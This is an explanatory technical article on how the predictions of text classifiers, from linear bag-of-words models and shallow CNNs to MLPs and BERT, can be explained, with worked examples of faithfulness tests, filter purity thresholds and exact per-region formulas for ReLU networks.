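# Explaining the predictions of simple and complex text classifiers, from shallow CNNs and multi-layer perceptrons to BERT

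## Text classifiers and what it means to explain one prediction

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a score or probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Text classifiers are used to filter spam, sort support tickets by urgency, and separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Developers build nearly all of them by machine learning, using a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, so that its outputs match the labels on a set of example texts as closely as possible. A classifier built this way can be very accurate even if none of its users know why it gave a particular text a particular label. An explanation of a prediction is an attempt to say why. It usually names the words or phrases that produced the label, and often gives every word a score, called its attribution, for how far the word pushed the prediction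 towards or away from a class.

How much we can trust such an answer depends a good deal on the kind of model. Four kinds matter here, and the example for all of them is an invented film review, "A slow start, but not bad at all." Most people would call it mildly favourable. It is hard to classify because "slow" and "bad" are both common in unfavourable reviews, and because swapping them gives "A bad start, but not slow at all", which has the same eight words but is less favourable.

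### From words to a score

A linear bag-of-words model counts how often each word of its vocabulary occurs in the text and ignores the order. Each word has one weight, and the output is a constant plus the weights of the words present:

log odds = b + w(word 1) + w(word 2) + … + w(word n)

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other, here positive over negative. Zero means an even chance, and a number below zero favours "negative". Suppose training produces a constant of +0.1 and these weights: "bad" −1.6, "slow" −0.9, "not" −0.4, "but" −0.1, "all" +0.2, and zero for "a", "start" and "at". The review then scores −2.7, which corresponds to a 94% probability of "negative". The model is wrong because it counts "not" and "bad" separately against the film and can't represent "not" cancelling "bad". It also ignores word order. However, the model is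 additive, which means that each word's contribution stays the same whatever else the review contains.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of hidden units between the counts and the output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum over the whole vocabulary and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. For example, a unit might give "not" and "bad" a weight of 1 each, with a constant of −1. Its value is 1 when both words occur once and 0 when only one of them does, so the output layer can use it to offset the penalty for "bad". What "bad" contributes now depends on whether "not" is present. But the swapped review must still get the same score, because it has the same counts. A common variant turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and combines these into a single vector before the fully connected layers, so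 the words have already merged before they reach the first hidden unit. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) call this a neural bag-of-words model in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. Plain MLPs on word counts classify better than their simplicity suggests. In *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, Galke and Scherp (2021) found that one wide MLP of this kind beat two recent graph-based networks, though not BERT.

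Convolutional networks recover some of the order. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, built a shallow text CNN by slightly modifying a design that Collobert and colleagues had published in 2011. Each word becomes a vector, and a filter, which is a set of learned weights spanning h consecutive words, scores every run of h words (every n-gram of that length) in the text:

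c_i = f(w · x_i:i+h−1 + b)

x_i:i+h−1 stands for the vectors of the h words starting at position i, joined end to end, w for the filter's weights, b for a constant, and f for a simple non-linear function. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest c_i for each filter. Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words. The example review has six windows of three words, five of four and four of five, so this network would compute 1,500 scores and pass 300 of them to the output layer. Since "but not bad" and "but not slow" are different windows, the network can distinguish the review from its swapped version. For each filter, max-pooling discards the position of the highest-scoring phrase, how often it occurred, and all lower-scoring windows. The words within the highest-scoring window are also mixed, since the score comes from a single sum over all their vectors.

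BERT-style models take this mixing much further. BERT is a transformer encoder, a stack of layers that each update a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it on unlabelled text by hiding some words and having the network predict them from the context on both sides. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples of their own task.

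The operation that moves information between tokens is attention, which is a weighted average. For each token the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. In the formulation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, written out for one token i, the result is

s_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

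where d is the length of the key vectors. The weight a_ij is large when the query at position i and the key at position j point the same way. Because of the division, all the weights for one token lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. If the query at "bad" matches the key at "not", the new vector at "bad" consists largely of the value from "not". A layer runs several of these averages side by side, with different matrices (the "heads"; the original transformer had eight per layer), adds the result to the old vector, and puts each position through a small feed-forward network. An average has no order of its own, so the model adds a position code to each token's vector at the start.

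The software puts a special marker in front of the text, and after the last layer the classifier applies its output weights only to the vector at that marker. As Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, the marker corresponds to no word of the language. Any effect "bad" has on the label must reach the marker's vector through attention, possibly by way of "not" or "but" in an earlier layer. The model need not discard information as bluntly as max-pooling does, but there is no longer a clean boundary between one word's contribution and the next.

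### Who uses which, and what an outsider can see

BERT is old by the standards of the field but still heavily used. An analysis published on Hugging Face (2025), the main public repository for open models, found that text encoders such as BERT made up more than 45% of downloads from the site's 50 most downloaded publishers, against 9.5% for decoders, the architecture behind chatbots. Downloads are a rough guide to how much a model is used, because they measure the retrieval of files, as Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, and leave out chatbots that customers reach over the internet.

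Instead of training an encoder, a user can prompt a large language model by describing the labels in plain language and asking it to choose one. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On IMDB film reviews, the best prompted model scored a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that counts every class equally) of 96.5, against 94.8 for the best encoder. On sorting news by topic, the encoder led by 94.6 to 91.4. A million IMDB requests cost about $33 with that encoder and between $843 and $2,120 with prompting. Stronger models have since succeeded both prompted models, so the accuracy comparison has probably shifted in favour of prompting. Prompting has become a common substitute for a custom classifier in the social sciences, although *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that results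 vary with the prompt, the task and the model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found that many recommended the practice without rigorous validation.

For explanation, a downloaded encoder differs from a model behind an API (an interface through which customers send text and receive an answer) mainly in how much access it gives to the model's internals. Some explanations come from the model's structure, such as the weights of a linear model or the phrases that scored highest on each filter of a CNN. Others are post-hoc, which means a separate procedure computes them after training. Gradient methods, for example, calculate how much the output would change if an input number changed slightly. In the linear model above, the gradient for the count of "bad" is its weight, −1.6. In BERT, computing the gradient takes a long chain of derivatives through every layer, which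 requires the weights.

A third group of methods requires only the ability to query the classifier. The investigator alters the text, submits it again and compares the outputs. LIME does this with many altered copies of one text and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Common versions of SHAP also work this way, averaging a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. These methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model that takes a text and returns an answer, but how well they work depends on how much information the answer contains.

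| What the investigator gets | What follows for explaining a prediction |
|---|---|
| The weights | Tracing, gradients and queries are all possible |
| Probabilities for every label | Queries only, but even a small effect of a word is measurable |
| The winning label | Queries only, and a word's effect is visible only if the label flips |
| Generated text | The same limit, and the label must first be extracted from the text; the model can also write its own explanation, with no guarantee that it is accurate |

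The restriction in the third row can hide the effect of every word. The linear model still returns "negative" if any single word is deleted from the example review, even "bad", so an investigator who saw only labels would find that no word had an effect. This restriction also arises in practice. Valdes Gonzalez notes that APIs for language models typically return discrete outputs, or likelihoods that are not comparable between providers or versions, while a fine-tuned encoder gives its owner the full probabilities.

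### Faithful, plausible, or merely close

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, "because of the slow start" is a sensible explanation of why the linear model classified the example review as negative, but it is mostly false, since "bad" contributes nearly twice as much as "slow". "Because of the word 'bad'" is more faithful, but it looks silly to anyone who has read the review.

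Unfaithful explanations are riskiest when they have consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, this may be the worst possible case. They also argue that asking people cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human ratings or the correct labels. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation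 simplifies and so loses information, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. It applies when the explanation is a surrogate, a small model that imitates the large one near one text or across many. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, measure it by the difference between the two models' outputs when the input changes. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. If "bad" and "awful" always appeared together in the test texts, a surrogate that put all its weight on "awful" would perfectly match a classifier that used only "bad". Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the assumption needed to treat matching outputs as proof, which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

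### Two deletion tests

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the prediction. The two in widest use appear in DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its predicted class for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

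comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing words that mattered should lower the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, because the chosen words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. In the linear example, the model predicts "negative" with probability 0.94. If the explanation picks "bad", deleting it leaves log odds of −1.1 and a probability of 0.75, so comprehensiveness is 0.19. Keeping only "bad" gives log odds of −1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.12. An explanation that picked "at" would score 0 on comprehensiveness and 0.46 on sufficiency, which are rightly poor scores. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that the model became more confident in its prediction after the chosen words were removed.

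Deleting "slow" alone lowers the probability by 0.08 and deleting "bad" alone lowers it by 0.19, but deleting both lowers it by 0.39, well over the sum of the two. The words do not interact in this model. Deleting "slow" lowers the log odds by 0.9, deleting "bad" lowers them by 1.6, and deleting both lowers them by 2.5, exactly the sum. The discrepancy comes from the nonlinear conversion of log odds into probabilities, which is one reason to score words in two-class problems on the log-odds scale.

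For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. These are their figures for a BERT-based classifier on film reviews. The first column measures how well each method's scores agree with the passages that human annotators marked.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
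|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The order of the three real methods by agreement with people is the exact reverse of their order by comprehensiveness. In practice, then, a more plausible method can be less faithful, but this is not always the case. On two of the other datasets, one for fact-checking and one for logical inference between sentences, LIME scored highest on both plausibility and faithfulness.

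In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied these measures to SHAP explanations of LegalBERT, a BERT variant pretrained on legal text. The model predicted the alleged violations in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. A change to the fine-tuning, meant to reduce bias, made sufficiency worse in all five training runs but left classification performance unchanged, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

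Deletion tests can produce text that is barely English, such as "A slow start, but not at all", so a large drop in probability may partly reflect the model's response to broken text. With BERT, there is also no independent record of the true reasons for a prediction against which to check the test.

### Why researchers study simple models

A simple model does have such a record. Anyone who doubts an explanation of the linear classifier can check it against the weights, and a method that ranks "slow" above "bad" for the example review is wrong, however sensible its answer looks. Leemann and colleagues generalize this as the recovery property, which means that a good explanation method should return the classifier's weights if the classifier is a linear function. Gradients do this, and so does a continuous version of LIME, up to an offset. Another approach is to use data in which a cause of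 the prediction is already known. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, describe earlier tests that checked whether a method pointed to such a cause, for instance in hybrid documents.

If a method fails such a test on a model with eight relevant numbers, there is little reason to trust it on BERT. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the method will work on BERT, because BERT may behave in ways that no additive model can.

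Researchers disagree about whether CNNs and MLPs belong on the simple side of this divide. Some, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, prefer models that are interpretable by design to post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. They cite attention weights, which many people took for explanations until experiments cast doubt on them. Small networks call for the same caution, because their hidden units have no predefined meaning and their inputs are often dense word vectors whose individual numbers a reader can't interpret. In the pretrained vectors that Kim used, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After fine-tuning on sentiment labels, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

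"Traceable" is probably the better word for these networks, though traceability is a matter of degree. Every step from the example review to a CNN's score can be inspected, but not every step is necessarily meaningful. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treated their CNN as a black box that needed explaining, although it had only one convolutional layer. Jacovi and colleagues had published a method for reading a CNN's filters the year before, but it assumes a single linear layer after the pooling step. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's CNN also had a hidden layer of 150 units there, so they had to devise their own methods.

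## Tracing a one-layer CNN's prediction to its phrases

One method, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni could not use, works backwards through a shallow CNN from the predicted label to the phrases behind it. It needs a single linear layer after max-pooling, a design that Kim introduced in 2014. That design beat the best earlier results on four of Kim's seven datasets. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) described it as a strong contender to replace the linear classifiers that researchers then used as baselines.

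In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) investigated how much of a one-layer CNN's behaviour a person can read from its weights. They trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative on three datasets: MR (about 10,000 sentences and snippets from film reviews), Elec (225,000 Amazon reviews of electronic products) and Yelp (598,000 reviews of businesses). Each word vector had 50 numbers, the filters covered two, three or four words, and the models had 10 or 50 filters.

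### The forward pass and the way back

Let w_1, …, w_n be the vectors of the words in a text. For filters that cover ℓ words, the network computes

u_i = [w_i; …; w_i+ℓ−1]

F_ij = u_i · f_j

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

o = softmax(W p)

Here u_i is the n-gram that starts at position i, f_j holds the weights of filter j, and F_ij is the n-gram's score on that filter. After max-pooling, ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix W holds one output weight for each class-filter pair, and softmax converts the class scores into probabilities. Kim's version also adds a constant to each filter score. It applies ReLU before pooling instead of after, which gives the same result because ReLU never reverses the order of two scores.

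With two classes, the softmax reduces to a sum on the log-odds scale:

log odds = Σ_j (W_pos,j − W_neg,j) × p_j

A one-layer CNN is additive like the bag-of-words classifier, but it sums weighted pooled values instead of weighted word counts. Each pooled value is either zero or the score of one n-gram in the text (ties aside), so each nonzero term in the sum is one phrase's score multiplied by one net output weight.

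Take the review "A slow start, but not bad at all" and an invented network with three filters, each three words wide:

| Filter | Highest-scoring phrase | Pooled value | Net output weight | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "not bad at" | 3.0 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| B | "a slow start" | 2.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| C | "bad at all" | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to +0.4, which gives a 60% probability of "positive". The table shows the network's actual calculation rather than an estimate of it.

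However, the table does not show how deleting a phrase would change the prediction. If someone deletes "slow", filter B returns its highest remaining score, which might be 0.9 for "start but not". Its contribution then shrinks from −1.5 to −0.54, so the log odds rise by 0.96 rather than 1.5. If a review repeats the same complaint word for word, deleting one copy leaves the pooled value unchanged. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness can therefore give a poor score to an explanation that accurately describes how the network reached its output.

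### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

A full trace is also long. Kim's network has 300 filters, so a trace can list 300 phrases for one sentence. Many of them are uninformative because max-pooling returns a maximum for every filter, even when the text contains nothing like the phrases that the filter responds to strongly.

Jacovi and colleagues give an example from a small ten-filter model of Elec reviews. A customer praised a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six of the ten filters counted towards "negative", but pooling still selected a phrase for each of them, including "good protection", with a score of 2.11. Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental because they are selected only when nothing else in the text scores higher. The n-grams likely to matter for the label are deliberate ones, which are selected because their filter scores them highly.

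To separate the two, they look for a threshold for each filter. They start with the filter's class identity, which is the class with the largest output weight for that filter. They then run the network on many texts and record, for each one, the filter's pooled value and whether the predicted class matched the filter's class. The purity of a threshold t is the share of matches among the texts that reach it:

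purity(j, t) = (texts with p_j ≥ t and a matching prediction) / (texts with p_j ≥ t)

Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.5 on eight reviews, and the network predicts "positive" for the second, fifth, seventh and eighth. Four values are at or above 2.2, and three of them come from reviews predicted positive, so a threshold of 2.2 gives a purity of 0.75. Every lower threshold gives 0.6 or less. Jacovi and colleagues use the lowest threshold that reaches the required purity, and found experimentally that a purity of 0.75 works well. Here their rule would set the threshold at 2.2 and discard the four lower values as accidental.

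They tested the idea by replacing ReLU with a function that sets every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. At a purity of 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled values on MR, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on Elec were similar. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99% of the values, so the filter contributed almost nothing useful.

This is good evidence that a network without the accidental values classifies just as well, but weaker evidence about why the original network made a particular prediction, because the original still multiplies every accidental value by its output weight and adds the result to the class score. Since the accuracy changed, at least a few predictions must have changed too.

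In a second review classified by the ten-filter model, the customer complained that the product "sucked", was not loud and had lights that didn't work. The shortened explanation lists the three phrases that passed their filters' thresholds: "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product". It leaves out the meaningless "work overall a", which scored 3.59 on a positive filter but fell short of that filter's threshold, although "sucked was not" scored only 2.89 on its own filter. Most readers would prefer the short list, and it probably contains the main reasons, but only the full list adds up to the score.

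A purity requirement of 0.75 isn't universal either. Jacovi and colleagues note that when a model has more filters, each filter agrees less often with the final label, so the same requirement discards more phrases. They recommend checking the value for each model and dataset. A filter could also reach 0.75 by chance if only a few texts exceed its threshold.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses a related problem in networks that take DNA sequences as input, where a filter can look relevant by chance. Its procedure groups filters with correlated scores into a tree. It can score a filter by its highest response anywhere in the sequence, which is what max-pooling computes. The procedure starts with the whole layer and works down the tree, testing whether each group carries information about the outcome that the remaining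 filters lack. It limits the probability of making even one false discovery, while purity thresholds offer no comparable guarantee. In a simulation with known causes, it found the groups that affected the outcome.

### Inside a phrase

The trace can go one level further down, from phrases to words. A filter three words wide consists of three slices, which Jacovi and colleagues call slots, and the score of an n-gram is the sum of one product per slot:

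F_ij = w_i · f_j(1) + w_i+1 · f_j(2) + w_i+2 · f_j(3)

In their Elec model, one filter's highest-scoring phrase was "poorly designed junk", with a score of 7.31. "Poorly" contributed 5.47 in the first slot, "designed" 0.97 in the second and "junk" 0.87 in the third.

Because every word has one fixed vector after training, it has one fixed score in each slot of each filter. A three-word filter therefore amounts to three lists of word weights, one for each position. Reading these lists avoids having to interpret the individual numbers in a word vector, which nobody can do. However, the lists don't show where the weights came from, and much of what shaped them lies outside the labelled data. In Kim's experiments on MR, accuracy was 76.1% with word vectors that started from random values and 81.0% with fixed vectors that Google researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news.

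The top words from each list may not occur together in real text, so combining them can give a misleading summary of a filter. For the filter above, they are "poorly" (5.47), "displaying" (3.06) and "landfill" (1.75), which together would score 10.28, but reviewers don't write "poorly displaying landfill". Across the filters of the Elec model, the highest-scoring n-gram in real text scored on average 30% less than the best possible combination of words, and it almost never had high scores in all its slots.

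Some of the high word scores are noise. In a filter that responds to praise such as "still working perfect", "crt", the abbreviation for an old type of screen, was one of the top words for the first slot. Phrases that begin with "crt" rarely have high scores in the other two slots. Pooling therefore rarely selects them, so training does little to correct the first score. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this by inserting odd word combinations that push filters beyond their normal range, but they left the attack to future work.

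They also found two other reasons for the gap. One is that a single filter often responds to several unrelated families of phrases. They took the n-grams that passed each filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. A positive filter from the Yelp model split into two groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", which got most of their score from the last two slots. The other contained phrases such as "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing", which got nearly all of their score from the first two.

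In Yelp reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't", so it does predict a favourable review, even though it looks out of place in a positive filter. An explanation that shows it as evidence of praise is faithful to the network. It also exposes a weakness, because a complaint that things "go wrong" at a restaurant would get the same high scores in the first two slots. Anyone who summarized this filter by its few highest-scoring phrases could easily miss the smaller family.

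The other reason is that some slots serve mainly to rule words out. Jacovi and colleagues searched for phrases that differed by one word from a high-scoring phrase but fell below the threshold. These come from one filter in the Elec model:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is surprisingly good" | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| "is not good" | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
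| "is extremely useful" | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| "is extremely limited" | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

This is how a shallow CNN handles some of the negation that a linear bag-of-words model can't. The filter still adds up separate word scores, so "not" in the second slot lowers the phrase's score by 3.4 points whatever the third word is. Unlike the linear model, however, the CNN then applies pooling, which can discard a low-scoring phrase in favour of a higher-scoring one, so that the discarded phrase contributes nothing. Because the filter only adds word scores, it can't also treat "not bad" as praise. For that the network needs another filter, such as A in the invented example, with positive scores for "not" and "bad" in neighbouring slots.

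An ordinary trace doesn't show this suppression, because "is not good" may never appear among the winning phrases. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose also marking such phrases in the explanation. They also suggest describing each filter by its class, threshold, purity, and phrase families, with examples of what each family excludes.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, use slot scores to give each word a single number. They divide each phrase's contribution among its words in proportion to their slot scores, then add up each word's shares over all the phrases that contain it. If the filters have no added constants, a share is the slot score times the output weight. Suppose "bad" has a slot score of 1.7 in filter A and 1.8 in filter C of the invented network. Its total is 0.9 × 1.7 − 0.4 × 1.8, or +0.81. The sum is correct,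 but a reader who saw only "bad: +0.81" would probably conclude that the classifier was broken. The phrase "not bad at" explains the positive total, which is a reason to stop the trace at phrases.

Cheng and colleagues made their network's predictions traceable without losing much accuracy. In their comparison, the network did better than Kim's on four datasets and worse on one, a small set of questions sorted by type. On two datasets of longer texts, they also classified each sentence separately and averaged the results, giving more weight to sentences that were clearly classified. This raised accuracy by about two points on both datasets. The gain is plausible because a max-pooling network otherwise keeps only one phrase per filter from the whole document.

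### When a hidden layer follows the pooling

All of this depends on the linear output layer. With the hidden layer in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network, the class scores have the form

y_c = b_c + Σ_u V_cu × ReLU(a_u + Σ_j H_uj p_j)

where H holds the weights from the pooled values to the hidden units, V the weights from the hidden units to the classes, and a_u and b_c are constants. Each pooled value still leads back to one phrase. What has gone is the single output weight that said what the phrase was worth. A phrase now matters only through hidden units that are above zero, and whether a unit is above zero depends on the other phrases in the text. The filter no longer has a fixed class identity, so the purity threshold has nothing to compare predictions with. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attributing features to classes is "significantly harder" in this case.

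Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni proposed Grad-CAM-Text as a replacement, adapting a technique called Grad-CAM from image classification. It calculates how strongly the score of class c responds to a small change in each pooled value, and multiplies that slope by the value itself:

E_c,k = max(∂y_c/∂p_k, 0) × p_k

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the filters that give evidence for the class. Taking the minimum instead gives the evidence against it. Each word's score is the sum of E_c,k over all filters whose winning phrase contains it. The method then ranks the winning phrases by the sum of their words' scores and returns the highest-ranked ones that do not overlap.

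Grad-CAM-Text treats the upper part of the network as if it were linear, using its slopes for this text. If there is no hidden layer, the slope is the output weight and E_c,k is exactly the phrase's term in the class score. With a hidden layer, the approximation can be poor. For example, suppose a single hidden unit, ReLU(p_1 + p_2 − 4), feeds straight into the class score with a weight of 1. If p_1 is 3 and p_2 is 2, the unit's value is 1 and both slopes are 1. Grad-CAM-Text therefore assigns the two phrases 3 and 2, a total of 5, although the unit added only 1 to the class score. Setting either pooled value to zero would lower the class score by 1, because the two phrases work only together, which the method can't represent.

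The method makes two further simplifications, unrelated to the hidden layer. It ignores slot scores, so in "not bad at" the word "at" gets as much credit as "bad". It also treats each class score separately, so a phrase that raises the positive score a little and the negative score a lot still counts as evidence for "positive", although its net effect is to favor "negative".

Even so, the output can be informative. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a lukewarm review of kitchen tongs whose handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". Their CNN classified it as positive with a probability of 0.514, and Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as the main evidence. A person would read the remark as evidence against a positive review. But the widest filters covered only four words, so a filter that responded to this phrase could not have included "didn't". The explanation points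 to a likely defect in the classifier, which a method designed to give sensible-looking reasons might have hidden.

They also replaced the layers above the pooling with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the pooled values, trained to imitate those layers. The explanation consists of the phrases that produced the values the tree checks. The size of the trees, which varied widely between tasks for the same architecture, gives some idea of how much complexity the hidden layer adds. For each class in a set of Amazon reviews, the tree needed more than 5,500 nodes and still reproduced the CNN's predictions with a macro F1 of only 0.85. For abstracts in computer science, mathematics and physics, which are easier to tell apart by keywords, between 325 and 565 nodes were enough for a macro F1 of 0.89.

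### Shallow CNNs in recent explanation work

Researchers still use shallow CNNs when they want reasons as well as labels. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) goes furthest in making such a network interpretable. Its input is a sequence of students' actions in learning software, not text. Training changes only the weights in the convolutional filters, and constraints force each filter to follow a template designed by experts, so that it can be read as a pattern of actions that are present or absent. This removes most of the guesswork about what a filter represents, provided that experts can specify in advance what a useful pattern looks like. That is much harder to do for film reviews than for a short list of possible actions.

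Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, instead used post-hoc methods to explain a shallow CNN. Their network has 128 filters, each five words wide, and reads up to 750 words of a news article. It averages each filter's scores over the 746 windows instead of taking the maximum, so a filter's output can't be traced to a single phrase. They compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. Integrated gradients was the fastest and scored best on comprehensiveness, with 0.287 against 0.173 for LIME and 0.127 for SHAP. On average, the label flipped after about five of the top-ranked words were replaced with blanks.

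An exact answer was available here too. The averages feed a single output unit, so the log odds are a constant plus one contribution from each window:

log odds = b + (1/746) Σ_i Σ_j W_j g(F_ij)

with g for whatever function the convolutional layer applies to its scores. A list of 746 contributions is too long to serve as an explanation by itself, but it would have been a better reference for the three methods than deletion tests. Siwek and colleagues themselves caution that replacing words with blanks can produce unnatural inputs, and they advise reading their figures only as relative comparisons.

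Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, kept max-pooling and the linear output but changed the input to word vectors from the last layer of a small BERT model. They wanted to find phrases that affect how people or institutions respond to a text. For one test with a known answer, they submitted 28,386 COVID posts from an existing dataset of posts on the Chinese network Weibo to Baidu's content-review service. The service gives a censorship probability of 1 only if a post contains a blacklisted phrase, and it also returns the phrase.

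The CNN predicted these cases with 87% accuracy. The filter with the largest output weight responded most strongly to "Wuhan Institute of Virology", and the most common blacklisted phrase was "Wuhan virus", which in Chinese is part of the institute's name. Ayers and colleagues judge that a researcher without access to the blacklist could have worked out at least five of the most common censored phrases from the filters. For comparison, a topic model produced topics that did not clearly match any of these phrases, and a logistic regression on n-grams picked out three of them.

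However, the trace explains less when the word vectors come from BERT. In Kim's network, the vector for "virus" is the same in every text, so a phrase's score depends only on the words in the phrase. BERT's vector for "virus" also carries information from the rest of the post. The label can still be traced exactly to a position in the text, but the words at that position may not be what produced the score. Ayers and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm whether the context a human reader takes from the post is the context the vectors encode.

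## What can be read from a multi-layer perceptron

The hidden layer that prevents a CNN's prediction from being traced phrase by phrase is a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In an MLP over word counts, the hidden layer takes those counts directly as input. A word like "good" has no single weight, because its effect depends on the other words in the text, though not on their order. If the hidden units are ReLUs, anyone with the weights can still write an exact formula for any one prediction.

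### One formula per region

Take an invented classifier with two inputs, good and not, each 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't:

h1 = ReLU(good − 2 not)

h2 = ReLU(good + not − 1)

z = 2 h1 − 2 h2

The score z is the log odds of "positive". If a ReLU unit's sum is above zero, the unit is on and passes the sum along unchanged; otherwise it is off and returns zero. Once we know which units are on for a text, we can drop the others, and the remaining network is linear.

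| Words present | h1 | h2 | Score z | Formula for this region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 good − 4 not |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" and "not" | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 good − 2 not + 2 |

The coefficient of "good" is +2 in the first row and −2 in the last. Each is exact for its own text, but neither works as a global weight, because the last formula would score "good" alone as 0 instead of 2, and the first would score "not" alone as −4 instead of 0.

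The same steps work for any number of words and hidden units. Let x_i be the count of word i, H_ui its weight in hidden unit u, a_u the unit's constant, v_u its output weight and b the output constant. Then

z = b + Σ_(u on) v_u a_u + Σ_i (Σ_(u on) v_u H_ui) x_i

The inner sum is the coefficient of word i for this text. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for any number of ReLU layers, which multiplies the weight matrices together after setting the rows of all "off" units to zero. Texts that switch on the same units share one formula and occupy a region with flat sides.

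The formula is ambiguous at the boundary between two regions. For "good" alone, the sum inside h2 is exactly zero, and the table lists the unit as off. Treating it as on would give the formula −6 not + 2, which also yields the correct score of 2 but attributes none of it to "good". Trained weights rarely produce exact ties, so this matters more in worked examples than in practice.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu et al., 2018) had earlier introduced an equivalent method, OpenBox. It also proposes explaining why an input lies in its region, using the conditions that define the region's boundaries. In the example "not good", the coefficient of −2 for "good" looks odd until one checks the condition for h1, which is good − 2·not > 0. The word "not" breaks this condition and so turns off the only unit through which "good" raises the output, which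 the coefficients don't show.

### How many regions there are

A network with N hidden ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of on and off units. Galke and Scherp used 1,024 units in their wide MLP, which gives too many possible regions to list. In practice, looking at the regions that contain real data is enough.

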